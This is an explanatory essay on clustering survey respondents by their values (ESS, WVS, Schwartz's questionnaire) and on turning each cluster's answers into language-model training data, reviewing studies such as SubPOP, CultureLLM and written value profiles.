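Nobody can tell what a group values from a list of 16 numbers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers with written value profiles in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of a person's ratings and asked it to describe the values that could explain them. A profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language, or conservative views on economics combined with populist ones on trade. They then fine-tuned a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, and tested it on people whose ratings it had not seen.

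Sorensen and colleagues measured how much a profile helps by comparing the second model's prediction error with that of a model given no information about the person. The error on each rating is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the person's actual answer. Suppose $p$ is 0.40 without any information, 0.50 with the written profile and 0.54 with the original ratings. The profile then reduces the error by 0.22 and the ratings by 0.30, so the profile keeps about 74% of the useful information. On the four large datasets in the study, the actual figure was above 70%.

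Demographics generally added little, usually too little to be statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, the dataset most like the surveys this field relies on, where demographics predicted answers better than written profiles did. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to political affiliation, which their demographic data included. The other large datasets concern hate speech, offensive chatbot replies and moral judgments. In the moral judgment dataset, each "rater" is an abstract value, right or duty instead of a person. The advantage of written profiles over demographics is therefore best established for judging offensive text. Using both was generally at least as good as using either alone.

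The profiles can also be used to form clusters. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles at random and used the second model to calculate how well each one predicted every person's ratings. A program then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the smallest total error when each person was assigned to the profile that best predicted their ratings. It replaced one profile at a time and stopped when no replacement reduced the error. The method resembles k-means, except that each centre is a text and the distance to it is a prediction error. People can belong to the same cluster without having rated any of the same items.

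Two clusters kept 51% of the useful information on OpinionQA and 60% on offensive chatbot replies. Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles. On OpinionQA, four clusters beat grouping by political ideology, the best single demographic trait, but they partly recreated it, since one cluster was almost entirely conservative. On offensive replies, the clusters cut across every demographic group and separated people by how easily they took offence, a difference that grouping by age or country would have missed.

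*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also uses written descriptions, but without clusters or fine-tuning. Abels and colleagues built the descriptions from the WVS questions behind two dimensions that Inglehart and Christian Welzel used to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. They turned each answer into a short statement about the person, and used the models' average answers to other WVS questions as the prediction for the country.

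Across 12 models and ten countries, these value descriptions usually predicted national averages better than naming the country or listing people's demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries that models otherwise represent poorly, such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality helped demographic descriptions a lot but value descriptions only a little, which suggests that the value descriptions already contained much of the same information. Survey answers also worked better when written as statements in ordinary language than when given as raw examples. However, both the descriptions and some of the test questions cover attitudes to religion, so part of the test is easier than it looks.

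The models' answers still varied much less than people's. A common remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities so that unlikely answers become more likely, but on an ordered scale this tends to drag the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues corrected for that with

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the model's original probability for option $k$, $q_k$ is the new one and $r_k$ is the option's position on the scale. A larger $T$ flattens the probabilities more, and $\beta$ tilts them just enough to restore the original average. Abels and colleagues set $T$ for each question by using human answers to the other questions. The spread of answers then came much closer to the human one. They caution that accurate averages for a population don't imply accurate predictions for the individuals in it.

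### New people, and people who fit no group

The main drawback of grouping by answers is that each new person has to answer some questions first. Li and colleagues tested how prediction improves with the number of answers, using people who were not in their system's training data. With GPT-J-6B, their most accurate model, the system correctly predicted 41% of a new person's other answers after one answer, 49% after five, 55% after 20 and 59% after 100. For people in the training data, the same model reached 55.6% from party affiliation alone, so a single question about party was about as useful for prediction as 20 questions chosen without any plan. Assigning someone to a cluster should take fewer answers than estimating all 16 of their numbers, and well-chosen questions would reduce the number further, but Li and colleagues tested neither.

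Even a person placed in the right cluster may be poorly represented by it. Two members of a cluster that puts security first may want opposite things from the same government budget if one is thinking of crime and the other of losing a pension. Any grouping depends on someone's decision about which differences count, and treats the rest as noise. Some researchers conclude that a model should learn each individual's values directly from what that person has said, and the results above give them some support. In Li and colleagues' data, people's own numbers predicted their answers better than even 50 clusters did, though by only one to two percentage points. Eight clusters were also much less informative than individual profiles for hate speech and moral judgments.

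Modeling each person individually takes a lot of data about them, while a cluster pools the answers of hundreds of people. Individual models also raise a privacy problem. A written value profile is a guess about someone's motives, and several sets of values may explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people may not want a system to infer or reveal their values and motives, and give this as one reason for using clusters. They also suggest letting people read and correct their own profiles, which would be much harder with a list of 16 numbers.

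## Preparing the answers and computing the clusters

A clustering algorithm groups people whose numbers are close, whatever the numbers mean. It will return neat clusters even if the researcher forgot to reverse a scale or coded "don't know" as a very high score. The researcher therefore makes many of the important decisions before running the algorithm.

### From answers to scores

Researchers first choose which questions to use. The PVQ makes this easy, because each item belongs to one of the ten values. For the 21-item version that the ESS used until recently, the GESIS scoring key assigns three items to universalism and two to every other value. Clustering on the 21 items instead of the ten value scores therefore gives universalism more influence than any other value.

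Short questionnaires measure each person imprecisely. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that the ten value scores have an average reliability of 0.57 with the ESS's 21 items and 0.77 with Schwartz's later 57-item questionnaire, where 1 means no random error. On the usual interpretation, about 43% of the variation in a typical ESS value score is random error. Averaging over hundreds of people cancels much of this error, but it also affects which cluster each person is assigned to. Someone who happened to overrate tradition on the day of the interview is more likely to be placed in a traditional cluster, so the cluster mean makes its members look more traditional than they are.

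The next step is to make high numbers mean the same thing on every question. All the PVQ items are scored in the same direction, so one reversal is enough, but the direction varies among WVS questions, so researchers have to check each one.

GESIS treats refusals, "don't know" and blank answers as missing. Survey files usually store these replies as numbers, often just above the top of the scale, so they will count as extreme opinions unless the researcher recodes them as missing. If a respondent answered only one of the two tradition items, a researcher can use that one. K-means can't place a person who lacks a whole score, so the researcher must estimate the score or drop the person. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, grouped more than 150,000 ESS respondents from 2008 to 2012. They dropped the 1.6% who had not answered the value questions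 and used a method that can handle partial answers.

Survey weights determine how much each respondent counts. Design weights correct for differences in people's chances of being selected. Population weights make each country count in proportion to its size. Germany has roughly 250 times as many inhabitants as Iceland, but in the 2012 ESS it had only about four times as many respondents. Without population weights, the clusters describe the pooled sample instead of Europe. K-means can use the weights by computing each centre as a weighted average. In this case, though, Rudnev and colleagues got very similar classes with population weights, with design weights alone and with no weights.

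### Centring and standardising

Some people rate almost everything as important, and others give few high ratings. Centring removes this difference by subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings. The table shows how four invented people rated two values.

| Person | Tradition | Self-direction | Average | Tradition, centred | Self-direction, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
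| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B put tradition first, while C and D put self-direction first. On the raw scores, A is 1.4 points from C but 4.2 from B. K-means with two clusters therefore groups people by how high they score, pairing A with C and B with D. One cluster averages 5.5 on both values and the other averages 2.5 on both, so a model trained on these averages would learn nothing about which value anyone prefers. After centring, A and B have identical scores, as do C and D, so k-means groups people by which value they put first.

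GESIS's guidance, which follows Schwartz's, is to centre scores from the full questionnaire by subtracting each person's average over all 21 items. It recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating values with other variables. It recommends raw scores for factor analysis, and for regressions that use several values as predictors, because those methods already correct for how people use the scale. Clusters meant to represent people's priorities should therefore use centred scores. Kang and colleagues describe their clusters on the original scale from 1 to 6, so some may differ mainly in how highly people rated everything.

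The psychologists Borg and Bardi argue that a respondent's average rating may be meaningful in itself, for example by reflecting their style of communicating, and that researchers may want to include it in their models. Keeping each respondent's average in a separate column preserves that option. Centring assumes that the step from "not like me" to "a little like me" is as large as the step from "like me" to "very much like me". Rudnev and colleagues avoided this assumption by leaving the answers unchanged and adding a term to their statistical model for each person's tendency to choose high ratings.

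Even after centring, people differ in how sharply they distinguish between values. *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2013) found six classes among 61,299 people in 33 countries using centred items. The largest class, with 38% of the population, had the weakest preferences. Each member's ratings were on average 0.7 points from that person's mean, compared with 1.5 points in the class with the strongest preferences. Magun and colleagues suspect that both classes partly reflect people's habits in answering surveys. Dividing each person's centred scores by that person's standard deviation would remove the difference, but it would also make someone who barely distinguishes between the ten values look as committed as someone with firm priorities.

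Standardising more often means dividing each value's scores by their standard deviation across all respondents, so that no value dominates the distances. Without this step, according to GESIS's figures for raw scores, the value on which Europeans differ most would count about 2.4 times as much as the one on which they differ least. Some researchers may want to keep that difference, since the PVQ measures all ten values on the same scale and people may really differ more about some of them. Standardising is harder to avoid with the WVS, because a question with ten possible answers would otherwise outweigh one with four.

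### Three ways to form clusters

K-means looks for the centres that minimise the total squared distance between people and the centre of their cluster,

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert x_i - m_c \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s list of scores, $m_c$ is the mean of cluster $c$ and $k$ is the number of clusters. It suits numerical scores and is fast enough for any survey. It tends to produce compact clusters of similar width even when the real groups have other shapes. The result also depends on where the centres start, so researchers run it many times and keep the solution with the lowest total.

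Hierarchical clustering starts with each person in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Ward's method, a common version, merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the same total squared distance. The merges form a tree, which the researcher can cut at any height to get two clusters or two hundred. Hierarchical clustering works with any measure of distance, including the share of questions on which two people gave different answers, so it can handle categories as well as scores. However, it never undoes a merge, and it compares every pair of people, which means about 4.5 billion pairs in a survey of 95,000 respondents.

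Latent class analysis starts from a theory of how the answers arose. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several unobserved classes and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. The probability of person $i$'s answers is then

$$P(x_i) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \pi_c \prod_j P(x_{ij} \mid c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of people in class $c$ and $x_{ij}$ is the person's answer to question $j$. A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that make the survey's actual answers most likely. Suppose that two classes are equally large. In the first, 60% call tradition very important and 70% call religion very important, and in the second 20% and 10% do. Someone who gives both answers belongs to the first class with a probability of $0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02)$, or about 95%.

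Latent class analysis suits categorical answers, and a variant called latent profile analysis handles numeric scores. Unlike k-means, latent class analysis also gives a measure of how certain each person's placement is. The product in the formula assumes that answers within a class are unrelated. If two questions are nearly the same, each person will answer both alike, and the fitted model may include extra classes just to account for that.

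Munro and Ng (2020) explain in *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses* why categories need this care. Averaging "better", "same" and "worse" as 1, 0 and −1 assumes equal steps between them. Splitting one question into several yes-or-no columns creates artificial negative correlations between them, because a person who picks one answer can't pick another. In their model, a person's group, such as their county or country, affects their chance of being each type, but people of the same type answer alike wherever they live. Magun and colleagues describe Europe similarly. All six of their classes appear in all 33 countries, but one that strongly favours concern for others over personal success includes 36% of the French and 4% of Russians.

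### Choosing and checking the number of clusters

All three methods leave the number of clusters to the researcher. In the elbow method, the researcher plots the total squared distance for two clusters, three, and so on. The total keeps falling as clusters are added, and would reach zero if everyone had their own cluster, so the researcher looks for the point where the curve bends and adding more reduces the total only slightly. Kang and colleagues chose 100 clusters this way. Real curves often bend gradually, so two people may choose different numbers from the same graph.

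The silhouette score compares each person's distance to their own cluster with their distance to the next one:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the average distance to the other members of the person's own cluster, and $b_i$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs in their cluster, 0 means they are on the border between the two, and a negative score means they would fit better in the other one. Researchers average the scores and prefer the number of clusters that gives the highest average. In the example of the four people, the clusters from raw scores mix people with opposite priorities, yet their average is 0.68, which most researchers would consider good. The silhouette measures how well the clusters are separated, not whether they differ in the intended way.

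Latent class analysis allows the use of information criteria, which reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. The best known is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + p \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed answers, $p$ is the number of quantities it had to estimate and $n$ is the number of respondents. Lower is better. In large surveys the penalty is often too weak to settle the matter. With the 2008 data, Rudnev and colleagues found that a version of the BIC fell with every class they added, by about 128,500 for the second class and still by about 8,000 for the eighth. Models with nine or ten classes failed to reach a solution. They turned to a likelihood-ratio test, which asks whether one more class improves the fit by more than chance would. In all three rounds of the survey, the fifth class passed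 and the sixth did not.

A resampling check tests whether the clusters depend on who was sampled. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, clusters it again, and compares the two results. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how much the two clusterings agree on which pairs of people belong together. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for agreement by chance. Comparing clusters across separate surveys is a harder test. Across the three ESS rounds, the answer patterns of matching classes had correlations between 0.976 and 0.997. Formal tests still rejected the hypothesis that the classes were identical, as they nearly always will with so many respondents, but most of the differences were small.

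### Types or a continuum

Stable clusters need not be natural types. Suppose people are spread evenly along a line between complete devotion to tradition and complete devotion to self-direction. K-means with two clusters will cut the line near the middle in every large sample, and the clusters will pass any resampling check, even though people just on either side of the cut are almost identical.

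Schwartz regards values as such a continuum, which researchers can divide into as many categories as they find useful. People could still form types by gathering at a few points on a continuous circle, but the evidence for a particular number of types is weak. Magun and Rudnev first found four clusters of Europeans with k-means, and then six with Schmidt in 2013. The published version of that work, by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2015), has five in 29 countries. All of these studies used the same ESS questionnaire. We would also expect the large class with weak preferences if most people were near the middle of a single cloud.

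Researchers can test for types more directly by generating artificial respondents who have the same averages and correlations as the real ones but come from a population without groups. They then run the whole procedure on these respondents. If the artificial clusters are as well separated as the real ones, the real clusters are probably just convenient ways to divide the population.

Slices can still be useful for training, but the right number of clusters depends on the purpose. Kang and colleagues chose 100 clusters of ESS respondents, while a 2026 study of the same ten values chose five clusters of WVS respondents. The studies used different surveys, scoring methods and algorithms, so the two choices are compatible. Clusters of about 550 people are large enough to estimate a mean to within about 0.1 points on the six-point scale, and they describe their members more closely than clusters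 of 19,000. Five clusters are easier to inspect and explain to the public. A developer who can't decide could try several numbers of clusters and compare how well each predicts answers that weren't used to form the clusters.

### Five clusters from the World Values Survey

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 95,000 respondents from the seventh WVS wave into five clusters. Because the survey doesn't measure the ten Schwartz values directly, Zhang and colleagues had five language models vote on which values each question expressed. They converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each value. They then applied hierarchical clustering to 20,000 respondents and assigned everyone else to the cluster of the most similar person among those 20,000. They chose the number of clusters by inspecting the tree and checked the choice with the silhouette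 score.

| Cluster | Share of respondents | Description | Three highest values, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | Power, universalism, conformity |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values | Self-direction, stimulation, universalism |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | Power, self-direction, universalism |
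| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction | Universalism, tradition, conformity |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction | Stimulation, power, self-direction |

The last two columns come from different parts of the paper, and they agree fully only for the Dynamic Challengers. The Quiet Conformists' three highest values don't include conformity, and the highest is self-direction, which is opposed to conformity. The Driven Achievers' list doesn't include achievement. The mismatch may arise because the descriptions compare each cluster with the others, while the lists rank the values within a cluster, but Zhang and colleagues write that they based the names on the highest values. A developer who used the names to write training data could easily teach a model the wrong priorities. The numerical profiles are safer to use, and the names add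 little information to them.

The scores are also doubtful. All five language models linked calling friends very important to both stimulation and conformity, two values that conflict in Schwartz's circle, whereas the PVQ counts loyalty to friends as benevolence. Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee a sensible interpretation. The scoring formula doesn't subtract a person's average, so a cluster that is low on everything may consist partly of people who rarely choose the strongest answer, like B and D in the example above. The percentages are shares of the survey's respondents. Estimating shares of humanity would require suitable weights, because the WVS interviews similar numbers of people in countries of very different sizes.

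Zhang and colleagues also asked 106 language models the WVS questions, in 625 contexts each, and found the human cluster nearest to each model. Of the 12 closed models they list in detail, nine were nearest to the Dynamic Challengers, the rarest cluster. Six of the nine came from OpenAI. The nine included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. Only one of the ten open models was nearest to that cluster. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the values of current models correspond to those of a human minority with an extreme orientation towards power.

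The distances support the weaker conclusion that the models seem to answer unlike most respondents. The closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with 0.69 for the Dynamic Challengers' average profile. When a model is farther from the mean than nearly all people, its nearest cluster is likely to be an extreme one, and extreme clusters are often small. Calling the models Dynamic Challengers also suggests an interest in power that their scores don't show. All ten of the models nearest to that cluster ranked stimulation first, but none had power among its three highest values.

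### When the sample doesn't match the population

An unrepresentative sample distorts both the size and the content of clusters. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 30% of the population, and half of the graduates and a fifth of everyone else belong to a certain cluster. The cluster contains 38% of the sample but 29% of the population. Weighting by education corrects the size if the graduates who took part resemble those who didn't. The content is harder to correct. If nearly all respondents are students, the algorithm will separate the students by small differences and group the few pensioners together, however much the pensioners disagree with each other.

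Training on such a sample passes the distortion on to the model. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 2017 German election survey. The researchers trained small language models to predict which party people had voted for, using only students (6% of the respondents), only residents of the state of Thuringia (5%) or only the unemployed (2%), and tested them on a random fifth of all respondents. They studied votes rather than clusters, but anyone who trains a model on survey answers faces the same problem.

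Many of the models' errors reflected the samples they were trained on. Models trained on Thuringians predicted too many votes for the Christian Democrats and too few for the Greens. When the input left out which party a person identified with, models trained on students predicted too many non-voters and too many votes for left-leaning parties. After training on students, models with three and eight billion weights still estimated the national result better than prompted models or conventional statistical methods did, probably because they combined the sample with information about German voters from pretraining. When trained only on unemployed people, they lost this advantage and predicted too many non-voters. A clustering algorithm has no outside knowledge, so it is likely to depend even more on its sample.

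Holtdirk and colleagues also tried reweighting the biased samples to resemble the electorate, though only for the conventional methods. Logistic regression trained on students misclassified about 30% of the votes without weights and 28% with them. For CatBoost, a more flexible method, weighting raised the error from 35% to 41%. Weights can make the few older or poorer people in a sample count for more, but they can't add people who are missing or correct for differences that the survey didn't record. For example, a student with the same income and opinions as a pensioner may still vote differently.

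The large probability surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. The ESS draws its respondents at random and aims for a response rate of at least 70%, so even a country that meets the target may lack answers from three in ten of the people selected. Researchers can adjust for the missing people's age, sex and education, but not directly for their values, which nobody has measured. People who distrust institutions or guard their privacy may be especially likely to refuse.

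## Turning a cluster's answers into training data

A cluster is a set of survey records, which may store an answer such as "very important" as the number 1. Language models train on text, so researchers have to turn these records into text examples, each with an input and a target, which is the output that training makes more likely. Researchers choose the wording of both and decide which of the cluster's differing answers the model should learn.

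### Forms of a training example

WVS interviewers ask how important religion is in people's lives and offer four answers, from "very important" to "not at all important". The table shows five kinds of training example that a researcher could build from a question like this.

| Form | Input | Target | What respondents never said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | A description of the group, the question and its options | The letter of an answer, or the share of the group that chose each one | The description |
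| First-person statement | A request to describe the role of religion in one's life | "Religion is very important in my life." | The sentence |
| Rating | A statement about religious education and a six-point scale | 5 | The rating, if the statement wasn't in the survey |
| Preference pair | A description of one respondent, and the question | "Very important", favoured over "not very important" | That the other answer is worse |
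| Generated text | The question in new words | The original answer | Any reaction to the new words |

Multiple-choice examples stay closest to the survey. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes each group with another survey question. For Southerners, the input begins with a question about where in the United States the person lives, gives the answer "South", and then presents the new question with its options. Because each option has a letter, researchers can read the model's whole answer distribution from its probabilities for the next word.

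Survey data doesn't include a cluster label for each respondent, so developers have to choose how to identify the cluster to the model. They can use an arbitrary label such as "group 7", which has no meaning for the model before training, or a written value profile. A profile lets the model draw on what it learned in earlier training about people with those values, but an inaccurate profile teaches it the wrong associations. For instance, the names of the five WVS clusters often didn't match the clusters' highest values.

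First-person statements resemble what an assistant writes, and Abels and colleagues found that untrained models predict better from statements than from raw survey answers. However, the wording can add meaning. For example, "My faith guides everything I do" is a stronger claim than a tick next to "very important". Using one fixed sentence for each answer avoids this.

Ratings add nothing if respondents gave them. Kang and colleagues calculated theirs from value scores, for arguments that no respondent had read.

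Preference pairs need two people who disagree. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, pair a participant in an experiment with another who answered the same question differently under the same conditions. Given a description of the first participant, the model learns to favour that person's answer over the other. But someone who chooses "very important" doesn't necessarily think the other answers are wrong, and some people who fit the same description probably chose them.

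Kolluri and colleagues also tried adding reasons, which they had GPT-4o-mini write from each participant's description and answer. One reason, which no participant had given, was that a headline about young people's lack of savings would hardly worry someone with a high income.

### New text from old answers

Surveys contain few questions, so researchers often have a language model write more examples. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with 50 WVS questions and trained models for nine cultures, defined by language. GPT-4 reworded each question, and a program kept the versions whose similarity to the original exceeded a threshold. GPT-4 then suggested synonyms for some of the words. Each question had five rewordings, and each rewording had two variants, which gave 500 new examples per culture. Every new example kept the culture's answer to the original question.

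A reworded sentence can safely keep the original answer only if its meaning stays the same. One of the printed variants changes the goal of making one's parents proud to "to bring vanity to my parents", which few people would endorse. Fifty people rated the similarity of generated and original sentences at 4.60 out of 5 on average. GPT-4's average was 4.99, so its ratings of its own rewordings seem to have been too high.

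Rewording also adds no information about what people in the culture think. Performance on most tasks improved with up to 500 generated examples, then fell on all of them with 1,000. Li, Sitaram and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training examples that don't help elsewhere.

Their tests mostly measured whether a model could recognise offensive or abusive text in various languages. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, used the same kind of test to examine whether WVS training makes models differ by culture. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures and tested every adapter on every culture's texts. For each culture, they divided its own adapter's score by the best score of the ten. The average of these ratios is 1 if every adapter does best on its own culture. For an instruction-tuned Llama model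 with eight billion parameters, it was 0.76.

Training on WVS data improved the scores of the version of Llama that had no instruction training, but it also cut the share of invalid responses from 20% to 15%, so some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right format. The instruction-trained version got slightly worse.

Adilazuarda and colleagues then added text from outside the survey. Adding examples of social norms from a collection called NormAd raised the ratio to 0.89, but adding Wikipedia articles about each culture as well lowered it to 0.76. In the two other models they tested, the full mixture made the adapters less distinct than WVS data alone did, so more text about a culture doesn't reliably make a model more specific to it.

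*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) distinguishes between judgments taken from surveys, synthesized questions and answers about a culture, and model responses that people have rated. Developers who mix these should at least label each example with its source, so they can later find out which source caused a change in the model.

### Three targets for one question

Suppose 45% of a cluster's members say religion is very important, 30% rather important, 15% not very important and 10% not at all important. A researcher can train on the most common answer, on individual answers in proportion to how often they occur, or on the whole answer distribution. The table assumes 1,000 members and a model that learns its target perfectly.

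| Target | Training examples | Model's answers after training | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | One, with "very important" | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.9 |
| Individual answers | 450, 300, 150 and 100 of the four answers | 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 0 |
| Whole distribution | One, with all four shares | 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 0 |

To turn the majority model's answers into the cluster's, 30% of them must move one step along the scale, 15% two steps and 10% three steps, an average of $0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.9$ scale points. A model that gave each answer 25% of the time would be only 0.6 points away. So a model that always gives the majority answer matches this cluster less closely than one that has learned nothing about it. Training on the majority answer is still in use. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains on the most common answer of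 each demographic group.

A model could also be trained to always give the cluster's average answer. Numbering the options from 1 to 4 gives an average of 1.9, which rounds to 2, "rather important". This model would be 0.8 points from the cluster's distribution, slightly closer than the majority model, even though only 30% of members chose that answer.

Individual answers and the whole distribution lead to the same result because of how training measures error. Let $p_k$ be the share of the cluster that chose answer $k$ and $q_k$ the model's probability for it. When the model trains on one person's answer, its error is $-\ln q_k$, known as the cross-entropy loss. Averaged over all members, this becomes

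$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy depends only on how much the members disagree, so training can't change it. Here it is 1.24 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the cluster's. It is never negative and is zero only when $q_k = p_k$ for every answer. Minimising the error on individual answers is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence to the whole distribution.

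Training on individual answers also gives the same training steps, on average, as minimizing the KL divergence. A model calculates a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, with $q_j$ the probability of option $j$. As the score of option $j$ rises, the error on one person's answer changes at a rate of $q_j - 1$ if that person chose $j$, and $q_j$ otherwise. If a share $p_j$ of the cluster chose $j$, the average rate is $q_j - p_j$, which is also the rate for the KL divergence. Training on individual answers leads to the same result, but the steps are noisier and it needs many more examples.

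The error on individual answers therefore can't fall below 1.24 in this case, even with a perfect model. Uniform guessing gives an error of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the error falls from 1.39 to 1.25, the model has learned nearly everything about the cluster's answers to this question, though a developer may think that training has barely worked.

Individual records and answer shares are equivalent training targets only if the model gets the same input for every member of the cluster. With individual records, a researcher can add details about each person to the input, such as age or answers to other questions. Shares discard the links between questions. If 45% of a cluster call religion very important and 45% oppose divorce, the shares don't show whether these are the same people.

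### SubPOP: training on whole distributions

Suh and colleagues compared all three targets as part of a much larger project. They built SubPOP from 3,229 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, using Pew's survey weights to calculate how each of 22 groups had answered. The groups are based on region, education, sex, race, income, party, ideology and religion. They overlap, since one person can be a woman, a Southerner and a Democrat. SubPOP contains about 70,000 question-group pairs, each with an answer distribution.

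The team excluded questions with more than ten options and those that depended on earlier answers. They also used GPT-4o to make small edits to questions that made sense only within the questionnaire. For example, a question listing "a cross" as one of several objects became "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?"

They trained one LoRA adapter for all 22 groups on each of four models. The training minimised the average KL divergence,

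$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_a p_H(a \mid q,g)\,\ln\frac{p_H(a \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q,g)}\right],$$

where $p_H$ is the share of people in group $g$ who gave answer $a$ to question $q$, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs of questions and groups. This loss is large when the model gives a low probability to a common answer. It doesn't use the order of the options, so it also works for questions without a scale. In a small trial, training directly on the Wasserstein distance gave about the same Wasserstein distance on new questions.

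Suh and colleagues compared the training targets using Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, and new questions from OpinionQA. To represent individual answers, they made 50 or 100 copies of each question and gave the copies answers in the same proportions as the group's.

| Target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Answers in proportion, 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
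| Answers in proportion, 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Whole distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

The numbers are average Wasserstein distances, apparently as fractions of the scale's length, so the 0.9 points in the example above would be 0.30. Training on the majority answer did only slightly better than uniform guessing, which scored 0.178 on OpinionQA. It would have done worse, but the model often couldn't predict the most common answer to a new question, so it divided its probability among several.

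The other two targets, the whole distribution and the copies, gave nearly equal results, as the derivation predicts. All four differences in Suh and colleagues' table are smaller than the rounding error, which they put at 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100, though they write that the whole distribution won by more than rounding can explain. The stronger reason to use the whole distribution is that it needs only 1% or 2% as many examples.

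The main results cover four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. OpinionQA comes from the same Pew panel as the training data but from different survey waves. Suh and colleagues took 133 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey run by another institution.

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Untrained, question-and-answer prompt | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
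| Untrained, with five examples | 0.166–0.186 | 0.175–0.217 |
| Trained on SubPOP | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Resampled humans | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row gives the distance between the real respondents and random resamples of them. No method is likely to do much better, because the survey itself is uncertain by about this amount.

On OpinionQA, training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt for each model. (Suh and colleagues give 46% as the maximum, but their table doesn't contain a reduction that large.) Even after training, more than half of the gap between prompting and resampled humans remained.

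For most models, the wording of the prompt affected scores less than training did, but the effect was not trivial. Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 with the question-and-answer description, 0.143 with a first-person one ("I currently reside in the South") and 0.209 when told to answer as if it lived in the South.

A result from Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on the writing of different communities, also supports the case against majority answers. The system failed to pick the most common answer for 56% of OpinionQA questions, compared with 73% for prompting, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than uniform guessing. A developer who measured only how often each system picked the most common answer would have preferred the one that represented the groups worse.

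Suh and colleagues started from base models, which have no instruction training. A chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 before fine-tuning (lower is better) because it often put nearly all its probability on one answer letter. After fine-tuning, it almost matched the base version on OpinionQA (0.109 against 0.106) but did clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121).

### New groups and new questions

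Training also helped with groups that were not in the SubPOP data. No training group was based on age, but the distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096, and for those 65 and over from 0.195 to 0.115. Across all the new groups, training closed 43% of the gap between prompting and resampled humans, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data.

Some of this improvement could come from the model getting better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues checked whether its answers changed with the group named in the input. When they asked the trained model to answer for people with one level of education, its answers were closest to those of people with the same or a similar level. The untrained model's answers didn't follow this pattern. Suh and colleagues didn't train a control model without group descriptions, which would have shown how much of the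 improvement came from those descriptions.

Developers who work with clusters can't rely on the same transfer. The model had already learned something about what "age 65 or over" means before fine-tuning, but a new cluster has no familiar name. A written value profile might work in place of one, but SubPOP contains only demographic, political and religious labels, so it doesn't test this.

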